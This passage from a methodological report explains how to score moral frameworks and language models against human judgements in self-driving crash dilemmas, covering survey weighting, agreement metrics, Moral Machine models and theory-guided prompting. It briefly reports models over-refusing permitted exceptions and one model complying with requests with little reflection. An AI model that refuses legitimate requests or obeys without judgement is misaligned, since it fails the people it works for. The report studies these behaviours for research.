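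Nobody pushes the bystander in Case D, so the most widespread of these effects gives no reason to expect people to judge Case D differently from Case A. Reading 1 of the humanity formula forbids swerving in D but permits it in A, and may therefore match common judgement less well in crashes than on the footbridge.

### Reweighting a sample

Many of the largest datasets come from people who chose to take part. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* puts the number of internet respondents to the Moral Machine at more than two million, and the 42-country study also used visitors to that website. Volunteers may differ from the population in age, sex, education and much else. Researchers can correct for a known difference by giving each respondent the weight

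*w* = (group's share of the population) / (group's share of the sample).

Suppose 800 men and 200 women volunteer to answer Case A, and 85% of the men and 70% of the women swerve. The unweighted result is 82%. If the population is half male and half female, each man gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each woman a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted result is 77.5%, halfway between the two groups' rates.

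The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it relies heavily on the answers of 200 women. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*². Here it is 1,000² / 1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 volunteers provide about as much precision as 640 people in an unweighted random sample.

Bourget and Chalmers used weights of this kind for the PhilPapers Survey. Women's share of respondents was 0.77 times their share of the target population, while specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were overrepresented by a factor of 1.54. Correcting for gender and specialisation lowered support for switching the trolley from 61.7% to 58.6%, and support for pushing the man from 21.4% to 20.2%. The uncorrected figures are slightly lower than those above because they include people who skipped the question or didn't know the issue. Bourget and Chalmers warn that respondents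 and non-respondents probably still differ in other ways.

Weighting cannot correct for a difference that nobody measured. Suppose that half the population enjoys puzzles about technology, and that 90% of these enthusiasts would swerve in Case A, compared with 60% of everyone else, so that 75% of the whole population would swerve. If 90% of the volunteers of each sex are enthusiasts, 87% of the sample will swerve, and weighting by sex will not change that figure. Nor would a larger sample remove the bias. With two million such volunteers, the margin of random error is about 0.05 percentage points, but the estimate is still 12 points too high. A random sample of 1,000 people would have a margin of nearly three points, but its estimate would usually be much closer to the true figure.

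Weighting also cannot supply the views of people who are missing from the sample. If nobody without internet access takes part, there are no answers from that group to weight. The same problem can arise when researchers remove participants. Cecchini and colleagues excluded 43% of the ethicists they recruited, and if those people judged driving differently, reweighting the others by age or sex would not necessarily reveal it. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge that someone who gives the same answer throughout might be expressing a firm conviction, although they think carelessness more likely.

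Researchers must also decide which population the weights should represent. Suppose 45% of people in a country of 90 million would swerve in Case D, and 75% in a country of 10 million. If both countries count equally, the average is 60% in favour of swerving. If every person counts equally, the figure is 48%, so the majority favours staying. A regulator in the smaller country would have little reason to use either figure, since 75% of the people it answers to would swerve.

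## Calculating agreement

Researchers can score a framework's agreement with respondents in several ways, and the choice of method affects how well the framework seems to do. Suppose people must choose one option in each of Cases A to D, and 80%, 70%, 10% and 40% of them, respectively, choose to swerve. These shares are invented, and the one for Case D replaces those used earlier. The table shows each rule's verdict and, in brackets, the share of people who made the same choice.

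| Case | Choose to swerve | Count rule | Course-keeping rule | Leximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Swerve (80%) | Stay (20%) | Swerve (80%) |
| B | 70% | Swerve (70%) | Stay (30%) | Swerve (70%) |
| C | 10% | Stay (90%) | Stay (90%) | Swerve (10%) |
| D | 40% | Swerve (40%) | Stay (60%) | Swerve (40%) |
| Average | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |

### Agreement rates and their ceiling

The simplest measure is the share of cases in which a framework matches the majority. Most people swerve in A and B and stay in C and D, so the count rule matches them in three cases out of four (75%) and the other two rules in two (50%). This measure suits a government that intends to follow the majority. But it does not account for the size of each majority, so the count rule scores zero on Case D even though 40% of people agree with it.

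Agreement with individuals is the average of the shares in brackets. If *a*ₖ is the share of people who gave the framework's answer in case *k*, and there are *K* cases, it is

(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_K) / *K*.

Agreement is the chance that a randomly chosen person agrees with the framework about a randomly chosen case. It is 70% for the count rule and 50% for each of the others.

A framework that gives one verdict per case cannot reach 100% on this measure when people disagree. Its maximum score, or *ceiling*, comes from matching the majority verdict in every case, which gives (80 + 70 + 90 + 60) / 4 = 75%. The count rule is only five points below this ceiling.

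The course-keeping rule and leximin have the same average but disagree in every case, because the course-keeping rule always stays and leximin always swerves. A paper that reported only the two averages would not show this disagreement.

An average also doesn't show how agreement is spread among people. A framework could score 70% by matching everybody in 70% of cases, or by always matching 70% of people and never matching the rest. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each person gains or loses from a system's choices, compared with choosing at random. Their measure gives more weight to choices that matter more to the person, and a designer can use it to limit the harm to any individual or group. The measure requires an estimate of how strongly each person cares, which a single forced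 choice doesn't provide.

### Correcting for chance

Two sets of answers can agree often just because one answer is common in both. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The expected agreement is what chance would produce if the rule and the majority each kept their overall proportions of "swerve" and "stay". The count rule gives "swerve" in 75% of cases, and the majority chooses it in 50%. By chance, they would agree on "swerve" in 37.5% of cases and on "stay" in 12.5%, so the expected agreement is 50%. The observed agreement is 75%, which gives κ = (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. The other two rules match the majority in half the cases, as expected by chance, so their κ is 0.

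Kappa is most useful when one answer dominates. Suppose the majority and a framework each stay in 95 of 100 cases and swerve in five, but both swerve in only one of the same cases. They agree in 92 cases, but chance alone would give 90.5, so kappa is only 0.16.

Kappa is useless for a rule that gives the same verdict in every case, and it is unstable when there are few cases. If support for swerving in Case D rose from 40% to 51%, the majority would favour swerving and the count rule's kappa would rise from 0.5 to 1, but the rule's agreement with individuals would rise by less than three percentage points.

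### Agreement among the respondents

Before comparing a framework with people, a researcher can ask how far the people agree with one another. *Krippendorff's alpha* is

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is how often two people disagree about the same case, and *D*ₑ is how often two answers would differ if they came from the pooled answers to all the cases. In Case A, two randomly chosen people disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. The figures for B, C and D are 42%, 18% and 48%, so the average is 35%. Half of all the answers are "swerve", so *D*ₑ is 50% and α = 1 − 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.30.

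Researchers often use alpha to check whether people who classify texts are following the same instructions, and take a low value as a sign of mistakes. In a moral dilemma, a low value may just mean people hold different views. Alpha can also be low when nearly everyone agrees. If 95% of people swerved in every case, any two of them would give the same answer about 90% of the time, but alpha would be 0 because their answers would not depend on the case.

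### Predicting how divided people are

The measures so far take a framework's answer to be one option. Some models instead predict a probability for each option, and a researcher can test them by asking how likely they made the answers that people gave. If *p*ᵢ is the predicted probability of swerving for answer *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if the person swerved and 0 if not, the likelihood of all the answers is the product of

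*p*ᵢ^*y*ᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(1 − *y*ᵢ).

*A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) used this formula to fit a model to Moral Machine answers. Researchers usually report the average negative log-likelihood, which is lower for better predictions and equals 0.69 for a model that always gives both options a probability of 0.5.

A framework that returns only verdicts must be given probabilities before its likelihood can be calculated, because a single dissenting answer would otherwise reduce that likelihood to zero. A common remedy is to assume that people depart from the verdict at a fixed rate. With a rate of 30%, the count rule scores 0.61 and the other two rules do no better than a coin toss. The best possible score, from a model that predicted the four shares exactly, is 0.53. The count rule is therefore about halfway from a coin toss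 to the best score, whereas its agreement rate is 80% of the way from 50% to the ceiling. The two measures differ because a fixed error rate assumes as much dissent in Case C, where people nearly all agreed, as in Case D, where they were closely divided.

Likelihood therefore suits a study meant to predict how people divide, but a few overconfident predictions can ruin the score. A model that gave swerving in Case C a probability of 0.1%, when 10% of people choose it, would score 0.69 for that case, about the same as a coin toss, even though it would match 90% of the answers.

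Another approach is to measure the distance between the predicted shares and the actual ones. With two options, the simplest distance is the difference between the predicted and actual shares for swerving. For a framework that always gives one verdict, this equals the share of people who disagree with it, so it adds no information beyond the agreement rate. The distance is informative for a system that varies its answers, such as the earlier machine that swerves at random as often as people do. In Cases A to D, that machine would be at distance zero from the respondents but match individuals only 65% of the time.

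Some studies compare the effects of features rather than the answers to individual cases. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, calculated how strongly each of the Moral Machine's nine features influenced 75 configurations of language models. The paper measured each configuration's distance from people as the square root of the summed squared differences between its nine effects and the human ones. This distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in model size, but it doesn't show the direction of an error. The human effect of age is 0.49, so a model with an effect of 0.29, which gives age too little weight, is as far from people on this feature as a model with an effect of 0.69, which gives it too much.

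*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) finds that language models can rank the outcomes of Moral Machine dilemmas similarly overall even though each mixes several different rankings, which is another reason for caution. For one language model, allowing for this mixture also improved *calibration*, meaning that options predicted to be chosen, for example, 70% of the time were chosen at a rate closer to 70%.

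### Ties

In Case E, one person dies either way. Suppose 65% of people choose to stay. The course-keeping rule also selects staying, but the count rule and leximin rank the two options equally, so the researcher has to decide how to score a tie. The table gives the average agreement with individuals over all five cases, except in the first row, which leaves out Case E for every rule.

| Treatment of the tie | Count rule | Course-keeping rule | Leximin |
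|---|---|---|---|
| Leave Case E out | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Half agreement, as for a coin toss | 66% | 53% | 50% |
| Agreement with everyone | 76% | 53% | 60% |
| Agreement with no one | 56% | 53% | 40% |

The course-keeping rule ties with leximin in the first row, beats it in the second and fourth, and loses to it in the third. The third method also puts the count rule above the ceiling, which is now 73%, and would give 100% to a framework that permitted everything. Counting a tie as half agreement is the fairest method when the car has to act. When the question is what is permissible, a tie should count as agreement only with the answer that either option is acceptable.

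*Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues, 2023) shows how ties arise on a large scale. It compares six principles with the choices of 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session. Each choice could respect a principle, violate it or be ambiguous. A person's score for a principle was the percentage of their choices that clearly fitted it, so ambiguous choices lowered the score just as violations did. Somebody who always followed a principle of sparing people who cross legally would still get a low score for it if most of their dilemmas didn't involve crossing signals.

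Kuilman and colleagues stress that their results depend heavily on how they formulated the principles. Under their "patient-centered deontology", sacrificing the passenger is preferable to hitting pedestrians, and the car otherwise avoids swerving. When this principle is applied by hand to the invented cases, the car swerves in B and stays on course in A, C and D, for an average agreement of 60%. The course-keeping rule, which other researchers label Kantian, gets 50%.

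Letting people say they are undecided changes what counts as a good score. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), a study of choices between patients, the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted 64.1% of individuals' decisions after seeing examples of their earlier ones. When people could also express indecision, it predicted 54.5%. But if a random guess is right half the time with two answers and a third of the time with three, the second result is slightly better relative to chance. It covers about 32% of the distance from chance to a perfect score, compared with 28% for the first.

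### Easy cases

A researcher can raise a framework's score without changing it, by adding easy cases. Suppose the study adds four cases in which staying in the lane harms nobody and swerving kills a pedestrian. Under all three rules, the car stays in its lane, and 98% of respondents make the same choice.

| | Count rule | Course-keeping rule | Leximin | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Cases A to D | 70% | 50% | 50% | 75% |
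| Agreement, with four easy cases | 84% | 74% | 74% | 86.5% |
| Kappa against the majority, Cases A to D | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kappa against the majority, with four easy cases | 0.71 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Every agreement rate rises, and the count rule's lead over the others shrinks from 20 points to 10. Kappa doesn't solve the problem, since leximin's kappa rises from 0 to 0.5 even though it gets no more of the difficult cases right. The Ethical Turing Test's focus on cases where ethicists agree probably raised its 88% result in the same way.

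A better comparison uses both the ceiling and a *baseline*, the score of some trivial method. Here the baseline can be the better of two fixed answers, "always stay" and "always swerve". The framework's position between them is

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline).

For the count rule in Cases A to D, this is (70 − 50) / (75 − 50) = 80%. With the easy cases, it is (84 − 74) / (86.5 − 74), which is also 80%. The easy cases contribute the same amount to all three numbers, so they cancel out. They would not cancel if the baseline were a coin toss, because a coin toss gets only half of the easy answers right.

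### Treating the cases as a sample

If a separate group of 1,000 people answers each of the four cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the count rule's agreement is about 69% to 71%. This interval accounts for the uncertainty from sampling people, but it assumes that a repeat of the study would use the same four cases.

Somebody who wants to know how well the count rule matches people in crash dilemmas generally should treat the cases as a sample too. If *ā* is the average agreement and *s* is the standard deviation of the *K* case scores, an approximate interval is

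*ā* ± *t* × *s* / √*K*,

where *t* depends on the number of cases. The count rule's case scores are 80, 70, 90 and 40, so *s* is 21.6. With four cases *t* is 3.18, and the interval is 70 ± 34 points. Its upper end is above 100%, a sign that the approximation is crude with so few cases. Even a million more respondents would hardly narrow it, but 100 cases with the same spread would reduce the margin to about four points.

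To compare two rules, the researcher should first calculate the difference between them in each case. The count rule's lead over the course-keeping rule is 60, 40, 0 and −20 points. The average lead is 20 points, with a margin of 58, so these four cases cannot show that the count rule would do better in others. Its 20-point lead over leximin comes entirely from Case C.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent draws from some larger set. Twenty versions of Case A that differ only in the pedestrians' clothing are closer to one independent case than to twenty, so the researcher should group them before calculating the interval. The interval does not cover kinds of case that the study left out. The Moral Machine, for example, left out cases that involve the use of a body.

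### What a neural network found in the Moral Machine data

The ceiling is easy to calculate when many people answer each case, but the Moral Machine generated so many different dilemmas that some had only a few answers. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) therefore trained a neural network to estimate how much of people's behaviour was predictable, then looked for dilemmas where the network predicted people's choices better than simple models inspired by moral theories.

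They used about 12.5 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians or animals. The simple models add up a value for each side and convert the difference into a probability:

*v* = Σ *u*ᵢ*l*ᵢ + Σ *λ*ₘ*f*ₘ

P(save left) = e^*v*(left) / (e^*v*(left) + e^*v*(right)).

Here *l*ᵢ records whether character *i* is on that side, and *u*ᵢ is the character's weight. The second sum adds principles, where *f*ₘ records whether a principle applies and *λ*ₘ is its importance. Agrawal and colleagues fitted *u*ᵢ and *λ*ₘ to 80% of the decisions and tested the models on the rest.

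| Model | Accuracy on held-out decisions |
|---|---|
| Same weight for every character | 57.1% |
| One weight for people, another for animals | 63.0% |
| "Utilitarian": a separate weight for each of 20 characters | 73.2% |
| "Expanded": the same, with penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally | 76.3% |
| "Expanded", with six types of dilemma added | 77.1% |
| Neural network | 77.4% |

The model called utilitarian differs from the count rule because it can learn that people value a doctor above a homeless person, a ranking that a utilitarian who counts each life equally would reject. The equal-weight model is closer to the count rule, but its low score of 57.1% probably reflects the choice of cases more than people's opposition to saving the larger number. Many Moral Machine dilemmas put the same number on each side and vary something else, such as age or gender, which gives a model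 that weighs everyone equally little basis for predicting people's choices.

The neural network outperformed the expanded model by only about one percentage point overall, but by much more in some dilemmas. In one, the car was heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and could swerve into a cat crossing legally. About 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the expanded model predicted 41% because its combined penalties for swerving and illegal crossing outweighed the extra value it gave a woman over a cat. In another, the car was heading for a man and could hit a boy instead. Only 11% of people saved the man, while the expanded model predicted 42% and the network 10%.

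Agrawal and colleagues concluded that people treat "humans against animals" and "old against young" as distinct kinds of dilemma, with a principle for each. Adding these and four similar types almost closed the gap with the network. These two principles therefore captured much of what the network had learned, although neither came from Kant, Scanlon or Ross.

The three researchers extended the method in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019), using about 15.2 million decisions. A model with only two "deontological" principles, against swerving and in favour of people crossing legally, predicted 63.0% of decisions correctly. The utilitarian model reached 71.9%, and a combination of the two reached 75.6%. After four rounds of additions, the simple model matched the neural network at 76.8%. The utilitarian model's higher score than the deontological model's does not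 show that utilitarianism describes people better, because the utilitarian model had twenty weights to adjust and the deontological model had only two principles.

Agrawal and colleagues compared the simple model with the network's predictions instead of the raw answers, because the largest gaps between a model and the raw answers are often noise. In the dilemma with the largest gap, 99.4% of 649 participants appeared to choose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Only 11% to 26% chose to kill the people in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues treat the 99.4% result as noise. Chance could hardly have produced it from 649 independent answers, so a recording error or repeated answers from a few users seems more likely. A researcher who trusted the raw data would have added a principle to the model to explain the result.

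In later rounds, the researchers identified three more possible patterns, which they tested in new experiments. When the alternative was a dog, people were less willing to save a criminal than another person, by 11% to 28%, and every comparison was statistically significant. People also seemed to excuse children for crossing illegally, but less so when an adult was with them. The results matched this pattern in seven of the eight comparisons where no difference was expected and three of the four where one was expected. The third pattern was that, in dilemmas without a crossing signal, people treated somebody they valued less, such as a man instead of a woman, almost as if he were crossing illegally when the car was heading for him. All eight predictions about this pattern were correct.

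The longer paper also gives an "empirical upper bound" of 80.4%, found by looking up the majority's answer to each dilemma. This is probably too high, because it uses the same answers to find the majority and to test it. If only one person has answered a dilemma, the lookup is always right. If three people answer by tossing coins, on average the majority matches 75% of their answers, though nobody could predict more than 50% of new ones. The true ceiling for one verdict per dilemma is therefore probably between 76.8%, the network's accuracy on unseen answers, and 80.4%.

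### Other models of crash choices

Holding out a fifth of the decisions can still leave the same dilemma in both the training and test data, answered by different people. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, avoided this by testing a small neural network on 1.7 million dilemmas that appeared only once in their data. It predicted the answers correctly 77.1% of the time, and a slightly larger version 77.5%. These results are close to those of 2019, so the earlier models had probably learned more than the answers to particular dilemmas, although the data were not identical.

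Goel and colleagues also mention a chance baseline of 77.7% for a different test, in which the correct answers came from weights extracted from the network and one answer was much more common than the other. Comparing this baseline with the network's score on another test could make the network look useless, but a baseline is only meaningful for a score based on the same cases and the same correct answers.

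The ceiling is higher for a model that uses information about the individual respondent. In Case D, a model that identified which 40% of people would swerve could be right about everyone. Kim and colleagues built such a model, which treats each person's moral weights as a variation on those of a group. They took the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 people, trained the model on eight answers per person and predicted the other five. Its predictions improved as they added people to the training group, while those of a model that treated each person in isolation did not. In a separate sample from the United States, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's predictions were less certain. This suggests that at least some of the unpredictability comes from real difficulty rather than careless clicking.

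Even perfect knowledge of a person's values may not be enough to predict every choice they make. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, tested models on simulated participants whose exact values they knew. The simulation included some randomness in each choice, so even a model given those values made mistakes. Each person's inconsistency therefore sets a second ceiling on agreement, in addition to the first, which reflects disagreement between people. A study of real people could estimate this second ceiling by asking each person the same question twice.

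An estimated ceiling depends on what information a model is assumed to have. *Centaur* (Binz and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model trained on data from 160 psychology experiments. In two experiments on economic choices, the model predicted people's answers better than the estimated ceiling because it could use each participant's earlier answers. When it had to predict each answer separately, it got only about halfway to the ceiling.

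*Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) applies an adapted version of Kim and colleagues' model to the virtual-reality driving data from Osnabrück and reports 82% accuracy. This is higher than the results for the Moral Machine, perhaps because the cases were easier. The driving study included many choices between one person and several, and about 95% of those decisions went the same way. Sivill puts less emphasis on the accuracy than on the assumptions behind it, such as that people's moral weights follow a bell curve.

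More recent work sometimes replaces respondents with fitted models. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) represents each of 137 countries by 24 weights learned from its Moral Machine answers, then combines the models' choices by vote on 10,000 randomly generated dilemmas. It excludes countries with fewer than 1,000 complete scenarios and those whose model predicted less than half of its own training data correctly. The second condition is lenient, since random guessing would be right about half the time. A policy that agreed with all 137 models would still disagree with people wherever the models predict their answers wrongly.

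### What a study should report

A percentage leaves out most of what readers need to judge it. The table lists six things to report with it, using the count rule in Cases A to D as an example.

| What to report | Entry for the count rule |
|---|---|
| Encoding | Choose the option with fewer expected deaths, and assume that the bystander in Case D dies |
| Case selection | Four cases written to separate the theories, with no easy ones |
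| Held-out results | 70% in all four cases, since nobody fitted the rule to the answers; a learned principle would need new cases |
| Baseline | 50% for always staying or always swerving |
| Ceiling | 75% for one verdict per case |
| Disagreement by type of case | Matches the majority in A, B and C, but not when the car uses somebody's body |

Researchers should take particular care with the last row, because an average can easily hide it. The five-point gap between the count rule and the ceiling comes entirely from Case D. If a study used twenty versions of Case A and one of Case D, with the same shares of answers, the count rule would score 78.1% against a ceiling of 79.0%. It would look almost perfect, even though most people rejected its verdict in the only case where the car used somebody's body.

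## Testing language models instructed to follow a theory

The count rule and leximin work in crash cases because somebody has written out the calculation in advance. A researcher can try to avoid encoding every case by hand with a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it. In *theory-guided prompting*, the researcher describes a case, instructs the model to judge it by a particular theory, and compares its answer with people's answers or its reasons with criteria written by experts. Much of the encoding then happens inside the model, so the cause of a bad answer is harder to find.

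### A prompt for Case D

A prompt for Case D could have four parts:

1. The facts: the car cannot stop, staying in lane kills two pedestrians, and swerving kills one bystander, whose body stops the car before it reaches the two.
2. One of the instructions in the table below.
3. A request to list the facts that matter under that instruction and then reason from them.
4. Two yes-or-no questions: may the car stay, and may it swerve?

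| Theory | Instruction | Verdict on swerving |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's humanity formula (Reading 1) | Forbid an option if the plan works by affecting somebody whom it does not aim to benefit | Forbidden |
| Scanlon's contractualism | State each person's strongest objection to each option, and compare the objections one by one without adding them up | Depends on whether being used strengthens the bystander's objection |
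| Ross's prima facie duties | List the duties for and against each option, then judge which weighs most, treating the duty not to injure as normally weightier than the duty to help | Depends on the weighing |

Only the Kantian instruction determines a verdict, so a researcher can mark the model's final answer right or wrong under that instruction but not under the other two. For Scanlon's contractualism and Ross's prima facie duties, the researcher must either add weights to the instruction or ask experts to check the steps in the model's reasoning.

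The results also need a control in which the prompt names no theory. Suppose a model forbids swerving in 90 of 100 runs with the Kantian instruction and in 85 of 100 without it. The instruction has then made little difference. This could easily happen in Case D. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025) compared fifteen models with people and reported that most of the models strongly rejected instrumental harm, which means harming some people in order to help others. The control prompt should still ask the model to list facts and reason from them. Otherwise the researcher cannot tell whether the theory or the extra reasoning changed the answer.

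The order of the options can also affect a model's answer. If a model swerves in 70 of 100 runs when the prompt mentions swerving first, but in only 30 of 100 when it mentions staying first, it is mostly picking whichever option comes first. A researcher who used only one order would report either 70% or 30% support for swerving.

Rewording a case tests whether a verdict depends on incidental details. *A Comparative Analysis on Ethical Benchmarking in Large Language Models* (2024) applied this test to medical dilemmas. Changing the context substantially lowered the models' scores, altered their ranking and sometimes reversed the pattern of their errors. Prompts about ethics did not always help.

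Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary by chance, but 100 runs of one model are more like one person answering 100 times than a sample of 100 people.

### Contractualist questions and rule-breaking

*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) tried an early form of the method on InstructGPT, an improved version of GPT-3. It used 148 short cases about breaking a rule against cutting in line, interfering with somebody's property or "cannonballing" into a pool. For example, 88% of respondents would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar cut in line, but only 5% would let somebody whose flight leaves in three hours do so.

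Their prompt drew on contractualist accounts of moral psychology. Before the final question, the model had to answer questions about the purpose of the rule, whether breaking it would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. This raised the model's weighted F1 score, which counts errors on both "yes" and "no" cases, from 53.9 to 64.5. Accuracy rose only from 64.4% to 66.1%, a difference of two or three cases. A program that always answered "no" would have reached 60.8%.

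The larger change was in the kind of mistake InstructGPT made. Without the extra questions, 98.5% of its errors were refusals to allow an exception that most people accepted. With them, the figure was 67%. Almost all the improvement came from the cases about queues. The model's predictions of how people's judgements would split got worse, with cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) rising from 1.59 to 3.20.

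Jin and colleagues also checked the intermediate answers. InstructGPT's F1 score on the purpose of the rule was 36.6, below the 41.5 expected from random guessing. The contractualist account depends on that purpose, so the better verdicts are weak evidence that the model was reasoning as the account describes. When the researchers asked for explanations of answers to an ordinary prompt, they left out 39% of the affected parties on average and missed, for example, the extra waiting time for everyone else in a queue.

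### Naming a theory

In *Rethinking Machine Ethics*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model with instructions based on justice, deontology and utilitarianism. The cases came from existing datasets. Some were labelled according to one of the three theories, and others according to ordinary people's judgements of everyday conduct. The table shows how often GPT-4 matched the labels, and the last column averages three sets of everyday cases.

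| Instruction | Justice cases | Deontology cases | Utilitarian cases | Everyday cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 59.0% | 64.5% | 76.0% |
| Justice | 81.5% | 77.0% | 73.0% | 89.8% |
| Deontology | 77.0% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 88.9% |
| Utilitarianism | 75.0% | 71.5% | 82.0% | 91.0% |

Each instruction worked best on the cases built for it, which suggests GPT-4 responded to the content of the instructions. But the instructions also described how the dataset's creators had chosen the labels. The justice instruction named impartiality and desert, the two ideas behind the justice cases. The utilitarian instruction concerned how pleasant the result was "to the person in the scenario". A utilitarian would count everyone's pleasure, so this instruction would be of little use in Case A.

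The everyday cases don't show which theory people follow, because all three instructions raised agreement by 13 to 15 percentage points. The prompt without a theory also didn't ask the models to think about the case first, so any request to do so might have produced much of the gain. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the models might have seen the test cases during training.

Instructing a model to follow a theory can change its answers without improving them. Without an instruction, Llama 2 identified only 6% of the justice cases labelled as wrong. With the justice instruction, it identified 92%, but its accuracy fell from 53% to 50% because it classified nearly every case as wrong.

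These scores describe models from 2022 and 2023 and say little about current ones. The problems of design apply to newer models as well.

### The reasons models give for crash choices

Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, used 640 crash vignettes based on the Moral Machine. Models from families including GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama, Gemma and Qwen each had to choose which of two groups a car with failed brakes should save. The researchers retried up to ten times if a model refused or used the wrong format, so the results don't show how often models decline to choose.

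Their classification scheme, MoralLens, contains 16 reasons, eight consequentialist and eight deontological. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled the reasons in each response. The researchers then subtracted the deontological share of reasons from the consequentialist share, giving a score from −1 (all deontological) to +1 (all consequentialist).

| | Reasons before choosing | Reasons after choosing |
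|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist minus deontological share | +0.052 | +0.230 |
| Tendency to save the larger group (0 to 1) | 0.792 | 0.641 |

Samway and colleagues say that reasoning before the choice tends to favour deontology. In their table, though, an average of about 53% of the reasons given before the choice were consequentialist, compared with 62% when the explanation came afterwards. Most reasons were deontological in dilemmas about gender and social status, but not in those about age or fitness. This is better evidence of a shift towards deontology than of a general preference for it.

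Models that reasoned first also chose to save the larger group more often. So how often a model agrees with the count rule can depend on whether it has to give its reasons before or after its answer.

The same study compared six models trained to reason before answering with similar models without this training. All six saved the larger group more often than their counterparts. The largest difference was between Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.58, and a version trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, at 0.87.

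The labels in MoralLens don't correspond closely to the theories in this report. MoralLens classes egalitarianism as deontological, but a utilitarian could also count every life equally, and models that cited egalitarianism more often also tended to save the larger group. None of the 16 reasons concerns using a person as a means or what people could reasonably reject, so MoralLens could not identify a Kantian or contractualist argument about Case D.

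### Comparing models with people, and across languages

Samway and colleagues studied models' reasons but did not compare their crash choices with people's. Takemoto's 2026 study made that comparison and found that larger models came closer to the human pattern. However, it measured the models' existing preferences, so it cannot show whether a model would follow Kant or Scanlon when instructed to.

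*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' and people's judgements of 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum and found that the models matched people closely when people largely agreed. People usually lack that consensus on crash dilemmas written so that the theories give different answers.

*Language model alignment in multilingual trolley problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the study of models' alignment with human values to trolley problems in several languages. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language* (2024) is more relevant to theory-guided prompting because it paired dilemmas with policies drawn from deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism. It tested GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama2-70B-Chat in six languages, including English, Spanish, Russian and Chinese, and found that their ethical reasoning depended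 on the language of the prompt.

Whether it is a fault for a model's verdict to change with the language depends on the task. A model that predicts public opinion should give different answers in two languages if their speakers disagree, but one that applies the humanity formula should forbid using the bystander's body whatever the language. If its verdict on Case D changes, a researcher should first check that the translation still makes clear that the bystander's body stops the car.

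### Duty, outcomes and obedience in PhilosophyBench

PhilosophyBench, by Benedict Brady and Matt Mandel, contains 100 everyday dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals*, the benchmark tests models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and classifies their responses as leaning towards duty or outcomes. In one scenario, a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline. Anthropic's Claude refused tasks that required lying, while xAI's Grok did almost anything users asked.

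The web summary *Ethical Stances Vary Sharply Across Models* names Grok 4.2 as the most consequentialist model and describes it as carrying out requests with minimal moral reflection. But a consequentialist has to consider consequences, so simply obeying requests is not consequentialist reasoning. Likewise, a model might refuse to lie because it was trained to be honest, without reasoning from duties.

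Another copy of the summary, *Frontier LLMs Split*, reports that instructions to emphasise rules made models much more sceptical of consequentialist arguments, and that the opposite instructions had a weaker effect. It also reports that GPT 5.4 had the lowest error rate, 12.8%, with errors decided by a majority vote of three evaluator models (Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). These second-hand figures need checking against the benchmark. If the summary is right about the evaluators, GPT 5.4 helped to grade its own answers, so human experts should check a sample of the grades.

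### Scoring reasons with a rubric

*MoReBench* (2025) scores how a model reasons rather than which option it picks. Experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental), and a response scores higher by meeting the positive criteria and avoiding the negative ones.

A small invented rubric for Kant's humanity formula in Case D shows how this works:

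| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| States that the plan works only because of the bystander's body | +3 |
| States that the bystander has not agreed to this | +2 |
| Discusses whether staying in lane would itself be a killing | +2 |
| Justifies swerving only by the number of lives saved | −3 |

The absolute values of the weights add up to 10. A response could meet all three positive criteria and avoid the negative one, scoring 10 out of 10, yet contradict the theory by permitting swerving because the two pedestrians have families. Another response that correctly forbids swerving but doesn't discuss whether staying is a killing would score 8. The researcher could add a criterion for the verdict, but only if experts agree on what the theory requires.

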